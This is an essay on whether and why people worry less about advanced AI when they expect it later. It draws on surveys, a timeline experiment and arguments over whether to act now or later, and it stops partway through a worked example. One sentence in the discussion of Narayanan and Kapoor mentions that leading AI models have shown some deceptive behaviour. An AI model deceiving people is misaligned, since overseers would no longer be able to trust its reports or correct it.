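# Why people worry less about advanced AI the further off they expect it to be

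## What is to be explained, and the terms needed

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some researchers regard it as an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They disagree about how large the risk is, and at least as much about when advanced AI will arrive. A person's forecast date, often called a "timeline", is the year by which they expect advanced AI or a given harm from it. A common assumption is that people with late forecast dates worry less than people with early ones. Polling, psychology, economics and moral philosophy all bear on whether they do, how much less, and why.

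Suppose Ann and Ben agree about advanced AI except for when it will arrive. Ann expects it in five years and Ben in fifty, but both put the chance that it ends in disaster at one in ten, and both have the same disaster in mind. Ann leaves her job to work on AI safety and gives money to groups that lobby for regulation. Ben finds the subject interesting and would tell a pollster that governments should fund safety research, but he spends his own time and money on other things.

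Ann has real counterparts. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. If that date is right, they argued, a pause or a substantial slowdown of frontier AI development is "incredibly urgent". They said the date matters because companies are not on track to make such a system safe in time, and because China could probably steal the method for training it. Both reasons concern how little time there is to prepare, so Ben, who thinks there are fifty years, could accept that two is too short and still feel no hurry.

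Ben's calm may be sensible. It may also come from simply preferring the present, from the vagueness of anything half a century away, or from a wish not to believe bad news. People like Ben may also be rarer than is commonly supposed, because in the most direct experiment, Menon and Zhang found that the forecast date made almost no difference to how concerned people were.

### Four measures of concern

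Pollsters and psychologists use "concern" to refer to at least four different things they measure, and expecting advanced AI to arrive later could lower one of them without changing the others.

Felt worry is an emotion. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults in the spring to pick every word that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% picked "cautious" and 47% "concerned". The question didn't mention a date or a particular harm, so a person who picked "concerned" might have been thinking of jobs, schoolwork or extinction.

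Judged probability is a belief about how likely a harm is, and a person can hold that belief without feeling anything. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, in October 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad.

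Priority is what a person thinks should get money, time and attention ahead of other things. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed broadly agreed that work on reducing AI risk should have higher priority. More than half also said that six scenarios, including misinformation and authoritarian control, warrant "substantial" or "extreme" concern. That question is closer to a measure of priority than of felt worry, because it is about what deserves concern, and a respondent can answer it without feeling worried.

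Support for policy is the easiest of the four to express, because a respondent gives up nothing by saying yes. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that 63% of American adults in 2023 supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Presumably far fewer had made major changes to their lives because such AI might be built.

Some questions mix the measures. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that over half of the respondents put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at or above the level they find acceptable. That answer depends both on how likely they think the catastrophe is and on how much risk they will tolerate, so a rise in the figure would not by itself show which of the two had changed.

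The same person can score high on some of these measures and low on others. For example, a resident of a city on a fault line may think a major earthquake within fifty years is more likely than not and vote for strict building codes, yet keep no emergency water at home and never lie awake worrying. If asked about her "concern", she could truthfully report that it is high or low.

### A formula for the value of acting now

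A simple formula helps to keep the explanations apart. For a harm that would come at time T, the value of doing something about it today is roughly

**value of acting now = p × S × w × e**

Here p is the probability of the harm and S is its size. The weight w is how much a harm at time T counts for a person compared with the same harm today. The early-work share, e, is the share of the risk that work today removes and later work would not. If someone would have found the same safety technique in 2040, still early enough to use it, finding it now adds nothing to e.

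Because the terms multiply, one very small term makes the whole product small, however terrible the harm. The table uses invented but not absurd numbers for Ann and Ben. Both discount later harms by 3% a year. Ben thinks work done today is a tenth as useful for his distant problem as Ann thinks it is for her near one.

| | Ann (5 years) | Ben (50 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, p | 10% | 10% |
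| Size, S | 1 | 1 |
| Weight, w, at 3% a year | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Early-work share, e | 1% | 0.1% |
| Value of acting now | 0.00086 | 0.000023 |

Acting now is worth about 38 times as much to Ann as to Ben. The early-work share accounts for a factor of ten, and discounting for a factor of a little under four. Discounting can produce a larger factor, but only at steep rates. Discounting alone would need a rate of nearly 11% a year to produce a hundredfold gap over the 45 years between the two dates.

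The formula leaves out the cost of acting and treats T as a single known year. A real forecaster spreads the probability over many years, so the proper calculation is to find the product for each year and add up the results. Someone whose best guess is 2076 but who gives advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 therefore has a small version of Ann's problem as well as Ben's.

### What each explanation changes

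Practical reasons for worrying less involve the probability (p) and the early-work share (e). A later date leaves more time to learn how to make advanced AI safe, which may lower p. Work done today may also not fit the systems that engineers eventually build, which lowers e. Similarly, a homeowner who will need a new roof in twenty years can care about keeping the rain out without buying the tiles this summer.

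Discounting lowers the weight given to a later benefit or harm. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a later benefit or harm counts for less than the same one now. At a rate r, a harm T years away has the weight 1/(1 + r)^T, which gives the 0.86 and 0.23 in the table. Economists study discounting through intertemporal choices, which are trade-offs among costs and benefits that fall at different times (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*).

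Pure time preference means giving something less weight only because it comes later. Someone who prefers $100 today to $110 in a year may have other reasons. She may doubt that the $110 will ever come, expect to be richer by then and need it less, or have a bill to pay this week. Her pure time preference is whatever preference remains without those reasons, when the size and probability of the reward are held fixed. Frederick and colleagues insist on separating it from the many other considerations that affect choices over time, and Ben's case shows why. An observer who saw only his inaction and attributed all of it to discounting would infer a rate of more than 8% a year, but his actual rate in the table is 3%. Philosophers dispute whether pure time preference is ever defensible where lives are at stake, but one has to know that Ben has it before accusing him of it.

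The abstractness of distant events affects how their probability and size feel. Psychological distance is how far away an event seems from oneself. *Climate Change From a Distance* describes four dimensions of it: when the event happens, where, to whom, and whether it will happen at all. Construal-level theory, developed by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, holds that people think of distant events more abstractly and that this changes their judgments. *The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory* gives the example of a person who will attend a conference in a year and thinks about learning of new research, while a person who will attend one tomorrow thinks about ironing. On this account, Ann imagines her own street and children, while Ben imagines "humanity" and "technological change". He may therefore assign the same p and S as she does and still not be moved by them.

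Motivated reasoning is forming or defending a belief because one wants it to be true, when the evidence does not favour it. For example, a man who has just bought a house reads the surveyor's warning about damp and starts looking for reasons to think surveyors are overcautious. Someone who dislikes the thought of an AI disaster can lower their estimate of its probability or push back the date by which they expect advanced AI. Pushing back the date may be more comfortable, because it does not require disputing any argument about the danger itself.

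If people predict later dates because they don't want to worry, a survey would show late dates and low concern going together even if dates had no influence on concern. Only an experiment in which the researcher assigns the dates can rule out this explanation.

The four measures also help distinguish these explanations. If abstractness explains the difference, Ben's felt worry should be lower than Ann's, but his stated probability should be close to hers. If his reasons are practical, they should affect his priorities first, and he should be able to state them. A lower stated probability is harder to interpret, because extra time to prepare and wishful thinking would both produce it.

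### Where forecast dates stand in 2026

Experts disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, partly because they define it differently. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under the panel's strict definition, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median year for superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, was 2047.

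Together, the experts' figures imply roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, so a median of 2050 still allows a substantial chance that AGI arrives earlier.

Other groups expect it much sooner. The median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was 2033 in February 2026, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The review warns that Metaculus seems to attract people unusually interested in AI, and that company leaders, who give even earlier dates, have an incentive to hype their own work. Most national security practitioners in the survey Mauro describes expect AGI-like systems within a few years. Lifland and colleagues are at the early end of the range, and also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

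It is harder to say when the public expects advanced AI. Members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute panel expected slower progress than the experts did. They thought AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours by 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Yet in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the median American answer in 2023 was two years for AGI and five for superintelligence. In Sweden a year later, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) found in *When Will AI Transform Society?* that only 28.4% of 1,026 respondents thought AI would ever do all types of jobs as well as humans, and most of those put it more than twenty years away. Oddly, more respondents, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Many respondents probably had no settled date in mind before they were asked.

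The wording of a question affects experts' forecasts too. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines would beat humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Two descriptions of nearly the same event produced dates almost seven decades apart, which is a reason to be careful about treating a forecast date as a precise belief from which concern follows.

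Forecasts have moved earlier since 2020, and this shift is clearer than the date they now point to. The Metaculus median was 50 years away in 2020 and seven years away in February 2026, even though the forecast date had moved two years later over the preceding year. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, published AI researchers' median date for machines that beat humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The panel's date of 2050 does not show that experts have since changed their minds, because the panel has different members and uses a different definition.

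Forecast dates have also moved in both directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks prominent forecasters who have published more than one date. Most moved their dates closer between 2023 and early 2025, several pushed them back during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them closer again.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts were somewhat closer. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved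 hundreds of other important open problems by October. These errors are a reason to suspect that the later dates forecast for advanced AI are too late, though if advanced AI is defined as able to do every desk job, it would need to do much more than mathematics.

It is unclear whether the public's expected dates for advanced AI have shifted along with the experts'. Long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, as Our World in Data points out, and most surveys capture a single moment. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans think AI is developing faster than they expected. This is consistent with expected dates moving closer, but it doesn't show when people expect advanced AI to arrive.

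## Does concern about AI fall with the forecast date? The direct evidence

Many AI experts say that a late date is a reason not to worry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 of them, mostly academic researchers, whether "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed. The survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Yet 77% also agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least about a fifth agreed with both statements. They may have had nearer catastrophes in mind, or thought that the worrying should be left to specialists.

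Agreeing with the statement doesn't show that an expert is calm because of the date. Someone who finds the whole idea of dangerous AI silly can agree that it is "too far away" to dismiss it politely. In Field's data, agreement was strongly correlated with the experts' other beliefs about AI. To learn whether the date itself matters, a researcher has to give similar people different dates and compare how concerned they are.

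### An experiment with three dates

In March 2024, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested whether 2,440 American adults worried less about "transformative AI" that takes over people's jobs when it was forecast to arrive later. They published the results in *The Journal of Politics*, and UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reprints the abstract.

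Menon and Zhang randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers ranging from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The predicted year was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group saw no date.

Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and reported how confident they were in those estimates. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies including a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work), limits on automation, money for retraining and more funding for AI research.

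According to the abstract, shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, even though the forecasts ranged from 2026 to 2060. If nearness drives concern, the people who read about 2026 should have been the most worried. Shorter timelines also generally did not increase support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups and compared them with the control group, the people who had read a forecast were somewhat more concerned about technological unemployment, but their policy preferences were no different.

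UC Merced's news article on the study, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), says that shorter timelines made respondents "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs. But it later says that participants who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than those who read about distant ones, and that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. These later statements fit the researchers' abstract, so "slightly more anxious" is probably a loose description of a small or pooled effect.

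The 2060 result is the reverse of what the usual assumption predicts. Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible. A nurse who reads in March 2024 that AI could take her job by 2026 may dismiss the forecast as nonsense and ignore the rest of the text, but she couldn't dismiss a 2060 forecast as easily. If they are right, changing the date also changed how likely readers thought the harm was, and the two changes had opposite effects on worry.

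The apparent difference between the dates could also be due to chance. The 2060 group differed significantly from the control group and the 2026 group did not, but this doesn't mean that the 2060 and 2026 groups differed significantly from each other. If the four groups were about the same size, each had around 610 people. A comparison of two groups that size will more often than not miss a true difference of a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average). If all three texts raised worry by about that much, chance would largely determine which of them reached statistical significance. The pooled comparison, with three times as many readers, would be more likely to detect the increase. The experiment provides no evidence that near dates worry people more, and only weak evidence that distant dates do.

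### How much the experiment can show

Menon and Zhang asked about job loss, not human extinction. In one respect, an effect of the date should be easy to find for job loss. A woman who was 45 in 2024 will be 81 in 2060, so she has good reason to care less about losing her job then than in 2026. That makes it more surprising that the nearer dates did not raise worry. But people have seen unemployment before, and they can save, retrain or retire early. They can do none of this about extinction, and a parent who isn't worried about losing a job in 2060 might still worry about a catastrophe that year. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the date affects worry about extinction.

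A more serious problem is that, according to UC Merced, the forecasts did not meaningfully change respondents' views on when job losses would occur. Without that change, the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether expecting harm sooner or later affects how much people worry.

Suppose, for illustration, that expecting job losses one year sooner raises worry by 0.01 standard deviations. Someone who expects them in 2026 would then be about a third of a standard deviation more worried than an otherwise identical person who expects them in 2060, a respectable effect for this kind of research. But if people who read the 2026 text come to expect job losses only two years sooner, on average, than those who read the 2060 text, the two groups' worry would differ by 0.02 standard deviations. An experiment with 2,440 people has almost no chance of detecting a difference that small.

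So Menon and Zhang would probably have found nothing even if believed dates mattered quite a lot. Similarly, a trial of whether salt raises blood pressure would reveal little if most patients didn't eat the salty food they were given. The experiment is better evidence about whether telling people that AI will arrive soon alarms them. It doesn't seem to, at least when they read a single short text about jobs. Menon and Zhang describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn".

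These beliefs may have changed since March 2024. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. These workers would presumably believe a two-year forecast more readily than Menon and Zhang's participants did, so a repeat of the experiment might shift expected dates more than the original did.

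Researchers can also try to make a danger feel closer without changing its date. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that did this, neither of them about AI risk. Participants spent a few minutes writing a story about their own lives, with an AI system suggesting details. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about the writer having to wait 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the second, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting the writer's daily life. Compared with people who read a ready-made story on the same subject, the writers felt that the issue was closer to them, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second.

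The effect on policy views varied much more. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16, and that gain was not significant when the comparison group had written about something unrelated. Part of this gap may come from the questions, because Ashkinaze and colleagues measured attitudes with two items in the first experiment and seven in the second. Still, the science-funding result resembles Menon and Zhang's null result on policy. People can come to feel that a problem is close to them without changing their policy views much.

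### Comparisons of near and distant harms

Other studies seem to support the usual assumption more strongly, because people in them took AI's present harms more seriously than extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present problems such as bias and misinformation, and they found no consistent evidence that it does.

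In the third and largest experiment, 4,800 Americans used a ten-point scale to rate whether AI was capable of causing existential and immediate harms, how likely those harms were, and how significant their impact would be. They rated existential harms well below immediate ones for capability and likelihood, and about the same for impact.

The impact ratings for human extinction are close to those for biased software and lost jobs, more likely because the scale is too short to show the difference than because respondents think these outcomes matter about equally. Someone who rates mass job losses at 8 can rate extinction at most two points higher.

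The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarises the study as showing that people fear for their jobs more than for their survival. But the capability and likelihood ratings measure how probable people think each risk is. The lower ratings for existential risk are therefore good evidence that people find it less probable, and only indirect evidence that they worry about it less.

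The ratings also can't show how people respond to a later date, because the likelihood question covered only the next ten years for every harm. Ben, who expects advanced AI in fifty years, would have to rate an AI catastrophe within ten years as very unlikely, even if he thought one was certain by 2080. Someone who thinks the whole idea is science fiction would give the same answer, so Hoes and Gilardi's data can't distinguish between them.

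Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, came closer to measuring priority. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, judged by how likely they were to prompt action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything very important.

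The themes of jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that it is hard to capture people's attention with "diffuse or long-term threats".

That conclusion needs caution because the method only ranks messages against one another, so the theme in last place might still affect many people if they saw it by itself. Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about extinction. In the mental health theme, a single badly received message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the result for the whole theme. To explain their findings, the researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers that have no link to their own experience,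 but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate in the case of AI.

People seem about as willing to say they are concerned about losing control of AI as about its effect on jobs, but much less willing to put loss of control first when choosing what would make them act. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. In their own five-country survey, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The questions differed, so small gaps between these figures mean little.

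Extinction differs from job loss in too many ways for either study to isolate the effect of time. Most people probably expect it later, if they expect it at all. They also think it less likely, have never seen anything like it and find it hard to picture. Any of these differences could explain the low ratings. Being able to picture the harm may matter, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also concerned catastrophe and did better than those about existential risk. But Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that the current state of global security helped the weapons messages. To isolate the effect of time, a study would have to describe the same harm, equally vividly and with the same probability, and change only the year. Menon and Zhang's experiment comes closest, but even there the year seems to have affected how believable the harm was.

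### High concern and early dates

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Only 11% were not concerned at all. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Most (86%) would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

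The survival question referred to "future AI systems" without giving a year, so a respondent could have been thinking of 2028 or 2080. The poll does rule out the simple explanation that the public dismisses existential risk as too remote to care about.

Many Americans also think that advanced AI is close. In autumn 2025, the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to steer technology away from large-scale risks. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. About two-thirds put the chance of significant harm to humanity at 61% or more if companies develop advanced AI without proper safeguards.

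The survey itself may have encouraged early dates. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that several large companies were working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow it within months or even weeks. But early dates also appear in other surveys, including one from before ChatGPT. *High-level machine intelligence*, part of an American survey published in 2019, found that the public gave such AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2026. Median forecasts were similarly early in the 2023 AIMS survey, in which only 23% of Americans trusted AI companies to put safety over profits, according to the Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*.

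Trippenbach and colleagues found that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. If half of Americans expect superhuman AI within five years, a late forecast date cannot be the main reason they rank it so low. Either they do not fully believe their own forecasts, or something else explains the ranking.

Swedes are more doubtful, but few of them think advanced AI will certainly arrive in the distant future. The table shows the answers Fors Connolly and colleagues collected in 2024, as percentages of those who answered each question.

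| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3 | 25.3 | 17.4 |
| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8 | 13.1 | 59.1 |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8 | 10.9 | 61.3 |
| AI performing all jobs as well as humans | 13.1 | 15.2 | 71.6 |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 9.5 | 24.5 | 66.1 |

Most Swedish respondents who expected uncontrollable superintelligence put it more than ten years away, while most who expected mass unemployment put it within ten. But only 10.8% of all respondents put uncontrollable superintelligence more than twenty years away, and six times as many said it would never come. Among those who expected AI to do every job, only about a fifth put it more than twenty years away, and nearly half expected it within ten. The survey didn't measure worry, so it doesn't show whether Swedes are calm about superintelligence.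 If they are, the most likely reason is that most of them don't believe it will happen.

No published survey of the public appears to compare how concerned respondents are according to when they expect advanced AI. Bryson Gillette asked the same 2,000 people about dates, long-term concern and the likelihood of harm, so the data for such a comparison exist. Its report breaks down answers by age, party, income and knowledge of AI. For example, 79% of the people who knew most about AI's current abilities thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. But the report doesn't break down concern by expected date.

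The nearest substitute is a comparison over time by Anthis and colleagues, who surveyed separate samples of Americans in 2021 and 2023. Forecasts for sentient AI were earlier in the second survey, although the median forecast was five years away in both. People also saw AI as more of a threat in 2023. These results are consistent with earlier forecasts causing concern. But OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and talking to a capable chatbot could easily make someone both expect sentient AI sooner and find AI more threatening, without either change causing the other.

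Sorting people by forecast date would have a similar problem. Swedes who expected one major effect of AI early tended to expect the others early too, whether the effect was good or bad. For instance, the dates for uncontrollable superintelligence and for medical breakthroughs had a correlation of 0.42. Older people expected superintelligence sooner than younger people did, and people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly expected it later. A person's forecast date therefore partly reflects their age, their confidence in their knowledge of AI and how fast they think technology moves in general, and each of these could itself affect their concern.

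## Practical reasons to worry less about a later danger

A person can care just as much about a disaster in 2061 as about one in 2031 and still do less today about the later one. She may think that people will have time to prevent it, that nobody yet knows how to help, or that something else will happen first. These reasons lower the probability (p) or the early-work share (e), not the weight (w).

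The computer scientist Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave an early and much-repeated version of this argument in February 2015. In Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people may one day be dying of pollution there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he worried more about jobs. He was still making the comparison two years later, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

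Ng claimed both that the danger is very far off and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. The second claim matters more, because distance is a reason for inaction only if it makes useful work harder to find. Someone who values all times equally would take an easy, effective precaution today even against a danger centuries away. If nothing useful could be done, there would be no point in working even on a danger five years away. Ng's dates also look too late now, since most expert forecasts put AGI decades away at most.

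Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate inventing AI methods from building products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing their habits to use those products. Electricity barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories. Similarly, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform society over decades, and see no use in envisioning what comes after that. They point out that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

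They still recommend acting now, with early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks, all of which would help however AI develops. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they complain that governments have done too little of this.

### The option of acting later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord attributed the main advantage of waiting to "nearsightedness". The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood and the best way to tackle it. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord expected most AI risk to lie 25 to 35 years ahead, and he thought specific research done that early could plausibly have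 less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

Waiting allows people to act later with better information and tools, but this is valuable only if they will still have enough time. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this point against Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long a solution would take. Russell also thinks the Mars comparison is false, since companies are already spending heavily on more capable AI. He instead compares AI development to a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe.

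Russell's other example, in *Human Compatible* (2019), is an email in which a superior alien civilisation warns humanity that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity replies with an out-of-office message. Russell first described such a warning to a London audience in 2013 and said that "pandemonium" would be too weak a word for how people would really react.

Both examples show that a danger can matter even when it is a few decades away. The asteroid is easier to prepare for because astronomers can calculate its path and engineers know roughly what deflecting it would involve. The alien example mostly makes people feel worried, and it is much less obvious what anyone should do in the first year after receiving the email.

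The economist Robin Hanson made this objection in *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020). He likens Russell's warning to telling people that some "thing" will "interact" with them at some future time, and that they will know much more a decade beforehand. He also compares it to warning people about nuclear weapons in the year 1500. In such cases, Hanson argues, it is usually best to collect general resources and wait. He adds that Russell wants the whole field to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives, which is far more than having a few people look into the problem.

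The comparison with 1500 seems too pessimistic now. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not alarmists, note that leading AI models have already shown some deceptive behaviour and that developers routinely test for it. Researchers can therefore study this behaviour today, although the systems of 2061 may differ greatly from current ones.

Russell and Hanson's disagreement depends mainly on how long preparation takes. Suppose advanced AI will arrive in exactly 35 years, and making it safe will take between 5 and 35 years, with every length equally likely. People who start now will finish in time. People who start in ten years will finish only if the work takes 25 years or less, a two-in-three chance. Waiting is therefore better only if work begun in ten years is more than one and a half times as likely to address the right problem as work begun now.

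A narrow piece of technical research could easily pass that test if Ord's estimate of a tenfold gain from waiting is roughly right. Training new researchers probably wouldn't, because those researchers can work on whatever problem proves important. Ord likewise favours early work that adds people, money and influence, or that helps identify which problems matter. Invested money might pay for twice as much work two or three decades later, and he thinks an hour spent recruiting others could produce a hundred hours of later work. He makes an exception for early technical research that shows whether a risk is credible or makes the subject respectable enough to attract other academics.

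There is little evidence about how long the preparation would take. Some research has to proceed in stages, just as a skyscraper has to be built one storey at a time, and Ord counts this as a reason to start early. But he is less sure of this reason than of his others, and the examples he knows from business involve a couple of years at most. Russell has become more pessimistic, and told TIME in 2023 that general-purpose AI now seemed much more likely to arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe (Henshall, *Stuart Russell*).

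The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, makes a more everyday argument against delay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It points out that people now wish earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and houses, borrowed less and prescribed fewer antibiotics. These are good examples of the harm delay can do, but in each case there was a fairly clear thing to do decades ago, and Ng and Hanson say AI lacks this. The list also leaves out preparations for dangers that never came.

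### What else changes with more time

Extra time can make a disaster less likely. Governments can pass laws, engineers can learn from small accidents, and companies can find out which systems to trust. This is the best reason to feel less worried as well as to do less, because it lowers the expected harm.

Having more time helps only if people use it. Ben can't count on five decades of preparation if he also thinks the distant date means nobody needs to start. Society also needs time to adapt after a dangerous system exists, and the change could still be fast even if it comes late. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that AI companies can use their own new systems immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect adoption to be slow, accept that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow adoption is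 therefore more reassuring about jobs than about cyberattacks.

Another catastrophe might also come first and make the preparation pointless. This is a sound reason to worry less, but only a little less. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.2% a year, it reduces the value of preparing for a danger 35 years away by about 7%. The chance would have to be about 2% a year to halve the value.

The uncertainty of distant forecasts is a weaker reason to worry less than it sounds. A homeowner who thinks the chance of a flood is equally likely to be 1% or 19% should insure as if she were sure it was 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk have no proper grounding and shouldn't guide policy. If so, a confident estimate that the risk is negligible has no proper grounding either. Uncertainty does reduce the probability of any one detailed scenario for how things will go wrong, and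 so the value of work that would help only in that scenario.

Predicted dates can be too late or too early. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the extraction of energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933. Less than a day later, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. But in the 1950s, the founders of AI research hoped to make a significant advance in a single summer on problems that Russell says researchers are still working on.

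Dafoe and Russell were replying to Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, who had asked colleagues when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who answered, 67.5% said it was more than 25 years away. Etzioni called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and took it as a sign that they saw no threat. Russell was among those who had given that answer.

### A worked example for 5 and 35 years

The formula shows how much these reasons could matter together. The numbers below compare an extra year of work today if advanced AI arrives in 5 years with the same year of work if it arrives in 35. Size and weight are 1 in both cases. The other assumptions are:

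- The chance of disaster is 10% if AI arrives in 5 years. Ord gave this figure for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI this century, according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). Thirty more years of learning and lawmaking halve it.
- Some other catastrophe comes first with a chance of 0.2% a year.
- A thousand people work on the problem every year, so they complete 5,000 years of work by the near date and 35,000 by the far one. An extra year adds a seventh as much to the larger total.
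- Today's research fits the systems of 2031 but has only an even chance of fitting those of 2061.
- A year spent training others yields half a year of extra research by the near date and ten years by the far one.

| | 5 years | 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, p | 9.9% | 4.7% |
| Early-work share of a year of research | 0.01% | 0.0007% |
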